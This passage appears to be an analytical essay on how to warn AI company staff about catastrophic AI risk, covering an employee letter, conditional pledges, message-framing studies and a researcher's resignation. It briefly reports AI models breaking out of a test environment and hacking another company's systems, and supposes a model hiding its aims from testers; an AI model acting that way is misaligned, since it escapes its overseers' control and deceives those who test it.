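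A signature is better evidence of concern when the signer risks something by signing. Suppose half of a company's staff are worried about AI. If the chief executive opposes a letter, perhaps 20% of the worried staff and 1% of the others sign it, so a signer has about a 95% chance of being worried. If the chief executive has signed it, perhaps 60% of the worried staff and 20% of the others sign, some of them to please him. The letter then gets about four times as many signatures, but the chance that a signer is worried falls to 75%.

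*Pacing the Frontier* is closer to the second case, at least at Anthropic. This doesn't make its signers insincere, since many of them, including Evan Hubinger, had publicly described the danger long before. But an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her chief executive, so we learn less from her signature than from that of an employee at a company whose leaders had stayed quiet.

Some people evidently still thought signing might harm them. Of the 1,134 signatures that akrolsmir recorded, 267 (about 24%) were anonymous. These signers may have been worried about their managers, future employers, strangers on the internet or their visas, but nobody has asked them. If every signer had been required to give a name, the list might have been a quarter shorter. But an anonymous signature can't influence a colleague who would have been impressed by the name.

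### What the signers agreed on

The signers had very different views of what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. Vie McCoy, another OpenAI employee, signed but said she was not in favour of stopping. Jacob Coxon signed in July and resigned from Anthropic in September. Amodei, who still runs the company, also signed.

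More people will sign a softer request, but their signatures are weaker evidence of what they want. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that they don't want a pause. If a government proposed one next year, some signers would support it, but others would fairly say that they had only asked for tools.

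Mowshowitz's defence depends on his claim that stronger wording would have lost many signers. This is plausible, since the earlier Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban and only a few employees of the leading companies signed it. But their employers hadn't endorsed that statement, and models hadn't recently broken out of a test environment, which may also explain the low number. The organisers could have tested the claim before settling on the text by showing "pace" to one random group of employees and "stop" to another. Losing a tenth of the signers would have favoured Soares's argument, while losing nine-tenths would have favoured Mowshowitz's.

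Organisers could also keep the broad request and still learn what the signers think. Everyone could sign the same text and then tick any stronger statements they accept, such as "I would support a six-month slowdown now if every leading company took part." The organisers could publish the totals without names. The personal comments on the statement's page show some signers' views, but only 76 people had left one when 1,171 had signed, and people with strong opinions are more likely to write comments.

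Soares's complaint is partly that an official who has heard nothing else about AI could read the statement and conclude that a promising technology needs better security. The 1,200 signatures would then make that misunderstanding more credible. Mowshowitz expects instead that anyone who sees so many AI builders ask for help will realise how frightened they are. An easy way to find out who is right would be to ask fifty congressional staffers to read the statement and then say what the signers fear.

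### After the letter

Altman said the day after publication that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. The letter's effect on later government action is hard to isolate, because the Trump administration was already restricting the release of advanced models before July. The signers also set no deadline and described no finished tool, so nobody can say when Washington has done what they asked.

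The companies kept building AI, which the signers' request allowed. The signers had asked only for tools to control the pace of AI development, while the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters in November demanded a ban on it.

Readers of Mowshowitz's essay disagreed about whether such a letter could work. One, who sometimes talks to policymakers, wrote that public statements like this are very useful because officials don't know what is important and need political cover to act. Another thought employees' letters succeed when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return after the board dismissed him. That reader expected little from a letter aimed at a government reluctant to cede control of AI to international bodies. A future letter could make requests of both governments and managers, and ask each company to publish what its rivals would have to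 do before it slowed down.

### Pledges that bind only if others join

A *conditional pledge* is a promise that takes effect only once enough other people have made it. An engineer might promise to stop work on more capable models for three months if at least 600 colleagues across the leading companies promise the same. She keeps working until they do, so she never has to stop alone.

People can also set their own thresholds. Suppose 500 engineers sign the pledge. One hundred will stop if at least 100 people stop in total, counting themselves. Another 150 will stop if the total reaches 250, and the last 250 need a total of 600. The organiser looks for the largest group in which everybody's condition is met. Since only 500 have signed, the last 250 are free to carry on, and the pledge binds the other 250. If 100 more engineers sign with the same threshold of 600, the pledge binds all 600 people,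 350 more than before.

This means no one has to go first, but people can still hope that others will act for them. Once 600 other people are due to stop, an engineer may prefer to keep her salary and let them bring about the delay. The organisers could set the threshold so high that every signature matters, but then a few refusals would keep the pledge from taking effect.

The pledge is also hard to verify. The organisers have to check that each person works where she says she does, preferably without emailing a work address that her employer can read. Later they have to check that people have stopped. An engineer who moves from training a model to speeding up its software may say she has kept her promise, and her colleagues may disagree. As AI agents do more of the research, a walkout by humans will delay less of it. Mowshowitz thinks AI staff will probably lose their leverage over time,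 so a pledge that takes three years to organise might come too late.

The company could also fire the people who stop work. American labour law protects some joint action by employees over pay and conditions, but it may not cover a protest about what the company builds, and it generally excludes managers. Employees on work visas would take the largest risk. A fund for legal costs and lost pay would help, and so would publishing only the number of pledges at each company until the threshold is reached.

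Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle for companies than for their staff. Competitors who agree to produce less can break the law even if they mean well, and an agreement among executives to delay new models might look like an agreement to produce less. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, named antitrust as one of the difficulties of a coordinated slowdown. Competitors who jointly ask the government for rules face much less legal risk, which may be one reason the signers addressed the US government instead of one another.

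Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that agreement is as hard as people assume. Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all say that AI poses a huge risk, and she asks what would stop them from deciding to pause together and then approaching China's leader. Antitrust law and the difficulty of checking on one another are two obstacles. If Wildeford is right that most signers don't want a pause yet, the four may also disagree about whether it is time to pause, and a pledge can't resolve that disagreement.

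Before asking anyone for a pledge, an organiser could survey AI staff anonymously about how many others would have to stop before they would, how long they would stop for, and what protection they would need. A pledge would be pointless if nearly everyone said they wouldn't stop at any number. But if thousands said they would stop once a few hundred others did, many of them would probably be surprised to learn how many people had given the same answer.

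## Choosing the wording

A speaker who knows what he wants to ask for still has to decide how to describe the danger. Nobody seems to have tested different versions of the same warning on AI company staff, so the evidence comes from other groups. This table lists the groups most like AI builders first.

| People studied | What they had at stake | What researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Careers in AI | How much they liked and agreed with some readings |
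| Chemical workers | Their jobs and their own safety | Perceived risk, the extra pay they wanted, plans to quit |
| Albertans, including oil sands workers | Livelihoods, for some of them | What they said in group discussions |
| The general public | Usually nothing | Beliefs, policy support and sometimes a small action |

Machine-learning researchers are the best match for this audience, but the study of them did not measure whether the readings had changed their minds. The study of chemical workers is more useful because it was a proper experiment on people with something to lose.

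### Hazard labels for chemical workers

In the early 1980s, Viscusi and O'Connor told 335 workers at four chemical plants that a new substance would replace the chemicals they worked with. They showed each worker a hazard label for one of four substances. The workers estimated their yearly chance of injury before and after seeing the label, and said how much more pay they would want. Viscusi (1996) gives the averages in *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law*.

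| Substance on the label | Workers | Perceived risk before | Perceived risk after | Extra yearly pay wanted (1982 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking soda | 31 | 12% | 6% | $0 |
| Chloroacetophenone, a tear-inducing irritant | 106 | 10% | 18% | $1,919 |
| Asbestos | 102 | 9% | 26% | $2,996 |
| TNT | 96 | 10% | 31% | $5,158 |

The asbestos label warned of cancer and told workers to wear an approved respirator and goggles. The TNT label warned of high explosives and explained how to store them. In the TNT group, 73% of workers said they would quit without extra pay. The raise they wanted would be worth roughly $17,500 today.

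The baking soda label only explained how to clean up a spill, and workers who saw it halved their estimate of the risk. A general fear of official warnings would have raised that estimate too, so the workers were responding to the labels' content. Their pay demands were also fairly consistent. Dividing the extra pay by the rise in perceived risk gives between $18,000 and $25,000 per expected injury for all three dangerous substances, which Viscusi considers comparable to what employers paid for risky work. *Effect of hazard warning on workers' attitudes and risk taking behavior* (Farid and Lirtzman, 1991) reports a similar experiment in Egyptian chemical firms, where more alarming labels also raised perceived risk and pay demands.

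The labels probably worked because each one named a specific substance and a specific harm to the reader. Workers also had little reason to suspect the labels were manipulative. Viscusi argues in *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* that warnings work when they give people new information convincingly, not when they browbeat people with what they already know. Two years into an American seat belt campaign, for example, use had risen only from 11.3% to 13.9%, when the goal was 25%. Drivers already knew that crashes could kill them. Another general warning will probably do as little for an AI engineer who has already sat through several talks about extinction.

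The chemical workers' warning was easier to accept than a warning about AI is for engineers. The label described a substance the workers had not yet handled, so believing it didn't mean regretting anything they had done. A worker who believed it could also ask for a raise, whereas an engineer who believes a warning about AI has nothing similar to gain. The workers also only told researchers what they would do, and some of the 73% who said they would leave might have stayed if TNT had really arrived at their workplace, especially if they had mortgages to pay.

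### What Albertans were willing to discuss

In the spring of 2018, 75 organisations held 55 workshops in Alberta, where 482 people talked about climate change and energy with others like themselves. The participants included farmers, business leaders and oil sands workers, so only some of them depended on the fossil fuel industry for their living. They marked up test passages and then discussed them. *Communicating Climate Change and Energy in Alberta* (Marshall, Bennett and Clarke, 2018) sorts the language in those passages into phrases that started a good discussion and phrases that stopped one.

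Recognising what oil and gas had done for people's lives helped to start a conversation, as did expressing gratitude for life in Alberta, talking about people's own choices, and admitting to not having all the answers. Blaming the industry ended conversations, even with people who shared some of the concern about climate change, because they felt accused too and defended their friends and families out of loyalty. Uncritical praise also went badly. A claim that Alberta had one of the best-regulated energy industries in the world divided the groups sharply, and people wanted to hear about the drawbacks as well as the benefits.

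Climate Outreach, the British charity that designed the workshops, also published advice on talking to oil sands workers. Many participants disliked the word "just" in "just transition" because it sounded like social justice politics, and they were reluctant to accept government handouts even if they stood to lose their jobs. The charity recommended "diversification" instead of "transition". It also quotes the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe on speaking to the leaders of a large oil company. She began with the benefits of fossil fuels, including the medical technology that had saved her life as a child, and then told them, "but we didn't know back then, and we know now."

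A speaker at an AI company can honestly begin with the benefits of AI, but Hayhoe's second step, telling people that nobody could have foreseen the problem, won't work there. Many AI builders knew about the risk, especially at Anthropic, so they would notice that the claim was false. The speaker could instead say what has changed since they joined, such as how much of the research AI agents now do.

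The workshops collected people's reactions but did not test whether their beliefs changed or whether any change lasted. They had no comparison group, and the organisers were looking for language that reduced conflict. Some of the language that succeeded also made a weaker claim. People responded better to climate change as "an emerging challenge" than as "a huge and immediate threat", perhaps because a challenge demanded less of them. A speaker who makes the same change will have a friendlier discussion but will be describing a smaller danger. Speakers can show the same respect for people's work without understating the risk.

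### Messages tested on the public

Experiments on the general public are much larger, but few participants would lose anything by believing the message. In a 2024 experiment, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues compared 11 climate messages and exercises with a control condition among 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a post about climate change. Participants could also do a tedious number-checking task to have real trees planted.

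No message was best at everything. An exercise that made climate change feel closer to home strengthened belief the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Gloomy facts about the consequences of climate change raised sharing by about 12%. None of the messages increased tree planting, and the gloomy facts reduced it, perhaps because people had less patience for a dull task after a gloomy one. Most of the gains came from people who weren't sceptical of climate change to begin with.

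Jan Voelkel and colleagues later tested ten much-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six moved attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. Campbell and Kay's result was much larger, though imprecise, which suggests that the remedy matters more than the wording. A speaker with limited time should probably decide what to ask for before polishing the wording.

**Expert agreement.** Telling people that scientists agree mostly changes what they think scientists believe. A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. Consensus messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In a 27-country climate experiment published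 in 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues found that these messages slightly increased belief and worry but had no direct effect on support for public action.

AI experts have no comparable agreement on the chance of catastrophe, so a speaker can't honestly use this kind of message for extinction. An experiment Viscusi describes suggests that admitting the disagreement won't weaken his warning. People judged the risk of nerve disease from air pollution after hearing two experts disagree. They treated estimates of 150 and 200 cases per million as equivalent to a known risk of 178, and estimates of 110 and 240 as equivalent to 191. The midpoint was 175 both times, so disagreement made the danger seem slightly worse. But these people had no reason to prefer the lower number, and an engineer with $10 million in shares might choose to believe the more reassuring expert.

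**Moral framing.** In 2013, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer largely removed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes by rewriting an environmental appeal to stress purity and contamination, which tend to matter more to conservatives. The effect may not be reliable, though. Vlasceanu and colleagues included a message based on purity, loyalty and respect for authority, and it did not rank first on any outcome. An equivalent for engineers might appeal to professional standards, such as by pointing out that a team is relying on a safety monitor it has never properly tested. This seems worth trying, if only because an engineer can check the claim.

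Frightening messages work better when they tell people what they can do. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 248 samples, totalling about 27,000 people, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations when they assured people that they could act effectively, and by 0.21 when they didn't. In a stricter 2013 analysis of a handful of experiments, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues found that threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond. The two analyses differ on whether fear alone has an effect, but both support giving people something to do.

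Most of that research is about health, where a frightened person can protect herself by getting a vaccine or quitting smoking, but an engineer can't protect herself from extinction that way. Telling her to "help make AI safe" gives her little sense of control, but she may be able to get one more test done before a release and see the result.

**New and old risks.** People also react strongly when a familiar risk gets worse. In a study Viscusi describes, 62% to 77% of consumers, depending on the type of injury, refused to buy a household chemical at any price if its risk of injury rose from 15 to 16 per 10,000 bottles. The same people would pay only a dollar or two more per bottle to cut the risk from 15 to 10. A speaker may therefore get more attention by describing what the newest model can do that the last one couldn't than by repeating an estimate his listeners have heard for years.

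A speaker should save his strongest words for the largest risks. When Viscusi asked 99 adults about a cancer warning that California had proposed for food, 69% thought it signalled the same level of risk as the 1965 warning on cigarettes. Smoking was far more dangerous than many of the products California's law covered. Calling both a biased chatbot and a loss of human control "catastrophic" makes it harder for listeners to tell which one could kill them.

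### Readings that machine-learning researchers liked

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes a 2022 pilot study with 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers went through eight introductions to AI safety, about three and a half hours of material in total, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

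They preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers writing for their peers. *More is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, did best. A talk by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power, given years before he joined Anthropic, did worst. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why it could be hard to give AI systems the right goals did second worst. They commonly complained that the readings were too philosophical or speculative, focused too much on fear and existential risk, and lacked empirical evidence.

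The ranking is less informative than it looks. Everyone went through the material in the same order and could see who had written each piece. Vael Gates, who helped run the study, had also given the talk that came second. A commenter calculated that the difference in liking ratings between Steinhardt's posts (5.7) and Gates's talk (5.4) could easily be due to chance. Another pointed out that Carlsmith's talk and Cotra's essay were probably the most direct about extinction. The researchers might have disliked the philosophical style, the lack of technical detail, or being told that their field could kill everyone. The ratings don't show which of these it was, and a speaker would respond differently to each.

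The text readers like most may also not be the one that does most to change their minds. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% may give a gentle article top marks and still put it at 1% afterwards. Agreement ratings are also a poor measure of persuasion, because people agree most with texts that repeat what they already think.

Cotra's essay compares humans training a powerful AI to an eight-year-old who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell an honest candidate from one who only says what he wants to hear. Noah Wilson gave members of the public a three-minute explanation based on this comparison, and 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. His pilot was small, had no control group and relied on people to judge how much their own views had changed. Still, an analogy from one of the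 researchers' least favourite readings seems to have persuaded some people. Nobody measured whether the researchers' own views had changed, so it may have persuaded some of them too. A better study would give each researcher one randomly chosen reading and ask for a risk estimate before it and again a month later.

### Does talking about extinction put people off?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction is a poor subject for mobilising the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They recommend talking about jobs and children first, then using public concern about them to win rules, such as independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

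They admit that nobody has directly tested these psychological explanations on warnings about AI. The first is also in some doubt. It relies on research suggesting that reminders of death make people defend their existing worldview, but a 2022 replication by Richard Klein and colleagues, with about 2,200 participants at 21 laboratories, failed to reproduce a classic version of that effect.

In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest overall and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which suggests that people don't reject all messages about catastrophe.

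This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show that any of them failed. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 9% of people to sign a petition, the extinction message 6%, and the other four themes 7% or 8%. The extinction message would rank last even though it persuaded some people to sign. The test also had no control group that saw no message, and it did not measure whether anyone became more worried.

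Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat in three experiments with 10,800 people, which Neuroscience News reported. Participants who saw the headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, which still worried them more. So extinction messages can change what people fear, even if Trippenbach and colleagues are right that other subjects are better at getting people to act.

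Results also depend on how researchers ask the question. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans to rate reasons for not developing it, and extinction was among the top-rated. But people may consider extinction an excellent reason to hold back a technology and still find a message about their own job more compelling.

Describing a real incident may make catastrophic risk easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which participants reacted to a script about AI risk as they heard it. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face,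 a company that hosts AI models, in July. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

Engagious called the effect sizable but gave no figures. The researchers had also changed other parts of the script, including an argument about AI making people dumber and an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Participants in July had supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) similarly found that voters' support for oversight persisted when the question was worded differently. Wording may therefore affect what the public believes about catastrophe more than which rules it accepts.

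These studies are a poor guide to talking with AI builders, who don't need a news story to learn that AI is powerful. Changing the subject to something more popular may also leave their beliefs about catastrophic risk unchanged, so a speaker who is worried about extinction has to say so at some point. For example, an engineer moved by a talk about chatbots and teenagers may back a child-safety law and think no differently about the model she is training.

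### Rewriting an accusation

Suppose a speaker wants to write to an engineer at Anthropic whose team builds AI agents that do research. His first draft is an accusation:

> You are building something that could kill everyone, and you know it. Every serious expert has warned you. You carry on because your shares are worth millions. Anyone with a conscience would have quit by now.

A more specific version could make the same claim about the danger:

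> The research agents your team builds may help cure diseases. They could also lead to an AI that kills everyone, and I think your work makes that more likely. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems, and people found out. Your agents are helping to design the next model, and if it hid its aims from its testers, they might not find out in time. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at your company, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Other researchers put it much lower. What would your agents have to do before your team stopped work on them, and has anyone written that down?

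The second version still warns that everyone could die. It also states that her work raises the risk, which the first version only implies. It includes "I think" because nobody has measured how much her team adds to the danger, and she may have good reasons to disagree.

The opening sentence about curing diseases follows the advice from Alberta to recognise what an industry provides. It is short because too much praise would sound like flattery, and it uses "may" because the cures don't exist yet.

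The new version drops "You know it" because the speaker doesn't know what the listener believes. It also drops "Every serious expert," which was false and could lead an engineer who spotted the mistake to dismiss the rest of the paragraph. Instead, it gives one estimate from a named person at the listener's own company and mentions that others disagree.

The remark about her shares is gone because it would invite her to defend her character, and perhaps her colleagues', instead of thinking about the risk.

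She has certainly heard about the July break-in, so mentioning it won't affect her as it did the focus groups. The next sentence, which connects the break-in to her own agents, is the closest equivalent to a hazard label for a substance in her workplace. If the speaker knows of a worrying test result from her project, he should use that instead.

The original ended by telling her that a decent person would have resigned. The replacement question gives her something she can do this week, and she may find out that her team has never agreed on when it would stop. She will probably ask the speaker what he wants, and if he does think she should resign, he should say so then.

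## Choosing who delivers the message

People judge warnings about AI by asking whether the speaker would say the same thing if it were false. Customers can judge a fishmonger in much the same way. They learn little when she says her cod is fresh, because she would probably say so on any day. They learn more when she tells them to skip the cod, because she is giving up a sale.

A *costly signal* is an act that makes a speaker more believable because she gives something up to do it. It works only if someone who didn't hold the belief would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice. An engineer who resigns over safety and loses her shares gives fairly strong evidence that she is sincere, but she could still be wrong, as were the mortgage managers who put their own money into second homes before the 2008 crash.

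### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave school students an interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued that prosecutors should have more power or less. The criminal had little influence when he argued for less, which would have benefited him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

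In 1978 experiments by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, students read a speech in favour of protecting the environment, in a dispute over a company that was polluting a river. The speech was more persuasive when the speaker's background or audience had led students to expect the opposite view. When a speaker told an audience what it wanted to hear, students thought he was insincere (*reporting bias*). When his background matched his speech, they thought he was sincere but had seen only one side (*knowledge bias*).

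When an AI researcher warns of extinction, some listeners may think she is advertising her employer's product, and others may think she has spent too long among people who talk about extinction. Resigning helps with the first suspicion but not the second.

Later experiments in politics found a similar pattern. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) showed Americans misinformation about climate change, followed by a correction from Republicans, Democrats or nonpartisan scientists. The Republicans' correction was the most persuasive. Adam Berinsky found much the same in 2017 with the rumour that American health reform would create "death panels" to decide who got care. Republican listeners may have believed these speakers because they spoke against their own interests, or simply because they were fellow Republicans. The 1966 experiment is easier to interpret because the criminal did not belong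 to the students' own group.

A 2019 experiment by Benjamin Lyons and colleagues used a talk by Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and then changed his mind. Hearing about his conversion moved people more than hearing him only argue for the crops. They thought his arguments were stronger, but they didn't find him more credible. This complicates the idea that people are persuaded by what a speaker has sacrificed, so someone who leaves an AI company should probably spend more time on what changed her mind than on what she gave up.

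### Messengers in the same line of work

American television weather presenters are both an audience for climate science and messengers for it. In a 2010 survey by Edward Maibach and colleagues, 54% of presenters thought global warming was happening, and more than a quarter called it a scam. That year, Jim Gandy, a presenter in South Carolina, began showing short climate segments in his forecasts. The segments became Climate Matters, a programme that gives presenters free graphics about the climate in their own area. By 2018, more than 500 presenters were taking part.

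After a year, Gandy's viewers understood climate change better than viewers of rival stations did, though people choose which station to watch. In 2020, Irina Feygina and colleagues avoided that problem by randomly assigning about 1,200 news viewers in Chicago and Miami to watch either local climate reports or ordinary weather reports. Those who saw the climate reports became more likely to think climate change was happening and harming their area.

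The presenters' views also changed. By 2017, more than 90% thought the climate was changing, though only about half thought humans were mostly responsible. The programme may explain part of this change, but the question's wording differed between surveys, the evidence was growing stronger, and some older sceptics had presumably retired. Presenters also don't earn their living from fossil fuels, so they had less to lose than an oil worker or an AI engineer.

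Farmers are a closer match, because they do have money at stake. Linda Prokopy and colleagues compared the views of nearly 5,000 Midwestern corn growers with those of climate scientists and the advisers who help farmers decide what to plant and spray. About 66% of the farmers thought the climate was changing, and 8% thought humans were the main cause, compared with more than half of the scientists. The advisers' views were much closer to the farmers' than to the scientists', so the people farmers listened to often would not deliver the scientists' message.

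Many of these advisers also sell seed or chemicals. A farmer knows his dealer profits from the advice, but he can check the advice at harvest, and the dealer wants his business next year. An AI engineer could similarly trust a colleague who owns company shares if that colleague's safety tests have held up before. She can't check a forecast of extinction that way, so this trust works better for claims about a model she can test.

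The best comparison of messengers is a trial that Ariel BenYishay and Mushfiq Mobarak ran in 120 villages in Malawi. They varied whether government agents, leading farmers or ordinary farmers taught two new techniques. Farmers were most convinced by people who belonged to the same groups or farmed under similar conditions. But the ordinary farmers worked much harder when they could earn a small reward for getting others to learn. Paying messengers doesn't necessarily make them less convincing, at least when listeners can see how the techniques work on the messenger's own land.

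Oil workers in Alberta also trusted fellow workers more than industry leaders. Nobody seems to have compared messengers among AI staff, so the following table is an inference from these other groups.

| Speaker | Why an AI engineer might believe him | Why she might not |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague on her team | He knows the work and would share any loss | He may know no more than she does |
| Manager or chief executive | He sees more of the company and has more to lose | He is still building, and she may agree only to please him |
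| Outside expert | The company doesn't pay him | He may not have seen its newest models |
| Former employee | He saw the work and gave something up | His knowledge dates quickly, and he may have a grievance |

A manager may be more useful for making it safe to speak than for changing beliefs. The executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* probably made it safer to speak. The colleague who ran the relevant test is probably a better choice for delivering a technical claim about a model.

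### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He also said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press were frightened in private.

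Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. He said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on them, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the safety work fake. In an interview with Mills the next day, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

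Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. If so, his first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before the company listed on the stock market. According to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, critics put his time there at six weeks. Coxon had written that he spent "the last three years" at OpenAI and Anthropic, which was accurate but could make readers think he knew Anthropic better than he did.

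Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That was true, but he still had shares in OpenAI. Frightening people could make him money if it makes AI companies look powerful and raises their value, or lose him money if it leads governments to slow the industry down. The OpenAI shares may also have made it easier for him to give up his Anthropic shares. A listener therefore can't tell from his shareholdings alone whether he was speaking for or against his own interest, although he clearly gave up something by leaving when he did.

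About 90 minutes after Coxon's posts, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the chance at over 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days and about 170 million by the middle of the month. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, which carried a similar warning, had reached about 6 million, by paddo's count. Leike had also made a sacrifice by giving up a senior job, so Coxon's sacrifice alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

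The thread may also have spread for other reasons. Paddo thinks it spread because people still inside the companies confirmed it. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the spread to events earlier in the year that had made the public readier to worry, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, also thinks the audience had changed, rather than the message. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, which Lambert considers normal practice. Hubinger, who had stayed in his job, replied so soon that nobody can separate the effect of his reply from that of Coxon's resignation.

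### An alarm, a blunder or an advertisement

Politicians mostly took the posts as a warning. Senator Ted Cruz, who usually argues for beating China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Others thought Hubinger had made a terrible public relations mistake. A third group saw the posts as "fear marketing" by a company weeks away from selling shares. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story the industry itself has imposed.

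The marketing theory doesn't easily explain why Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's alignment research, would say the company has no plan for controlling its future products. A critic could answer that candour is part of Anthropic's brand, but then the accusation would again fit almost anything he said.

Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, tried to answer the critics. He wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) asked whether he and his colleagues would still do that once the flotation had made them rich. The question is fair, because nobody can offer him that trade, so he will never have to keep his promise. But Thomas wouldn't be a hypocrite for keeping his shares, since destroying them would not improve the chance of survival by 1%. If he wanted to show that he meant it, he could give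 up shares in a way that outsiders could verify.

Some of the confusion came from the 10% figure. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public hears it as they would hear an airline's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of a crash. A messenger whose colleagues understand the figure may still need to explain it to everyone else.

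### Did any colleagues change their minds?

The resignation clearly got the public's attention. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of interest in AI risk in the following days, with company leaders' calls for a slowdown adding to it. The resignation's effect on people who build AI is much less clear.

The best evidence is an internal Anthropic group chat that the *New York Times* saw. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarises the report. Two employees in the chat had learned nothing new about the danger from Coxon. One wrote that he had only made public what they had all been saying, and the other was glad that he had.

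Other staff had also voiced worries before Coxon resigned, many by signing *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote two days before Coxon's post that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, publicly asked whether things were moving too fast.

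Coxon probably made others more willing to speak. Dozens of people in the industry backed him publicly, according to the CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Paddo describes this as a *preference cascade*, in which people reveal an opinion they already held because others have begun to. Worried staff who saw a respected safety leader agree with Coxon under his own name would know they weren't alone.

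Public support is a poor guide to how many colleagues agreed with Coxon, because those who disagreed had good reasons to stay out of a furious argument. Lambert, who knows many people in the field, thinks a substantial group at the leading companies shares Coxon's views but isn't sure it is a majority. One simple check would be to count how many of the 267 anonymous signers of *Pacing the Frontier* added their names after 8 September.

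The resignation was also followed by some movement on policy. Four days later, Dario Amodei published an essay on pacing AI development, and the next day he said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Sam Altman and Elon Musk accepted his proposal to place independent monitors inside their companies. But paddo notes that Coxon had said a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. The essay followed a summer of calls for a slowdown, so Amodei might have published it even without the resignation.

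### The person who leaves and the person who stays

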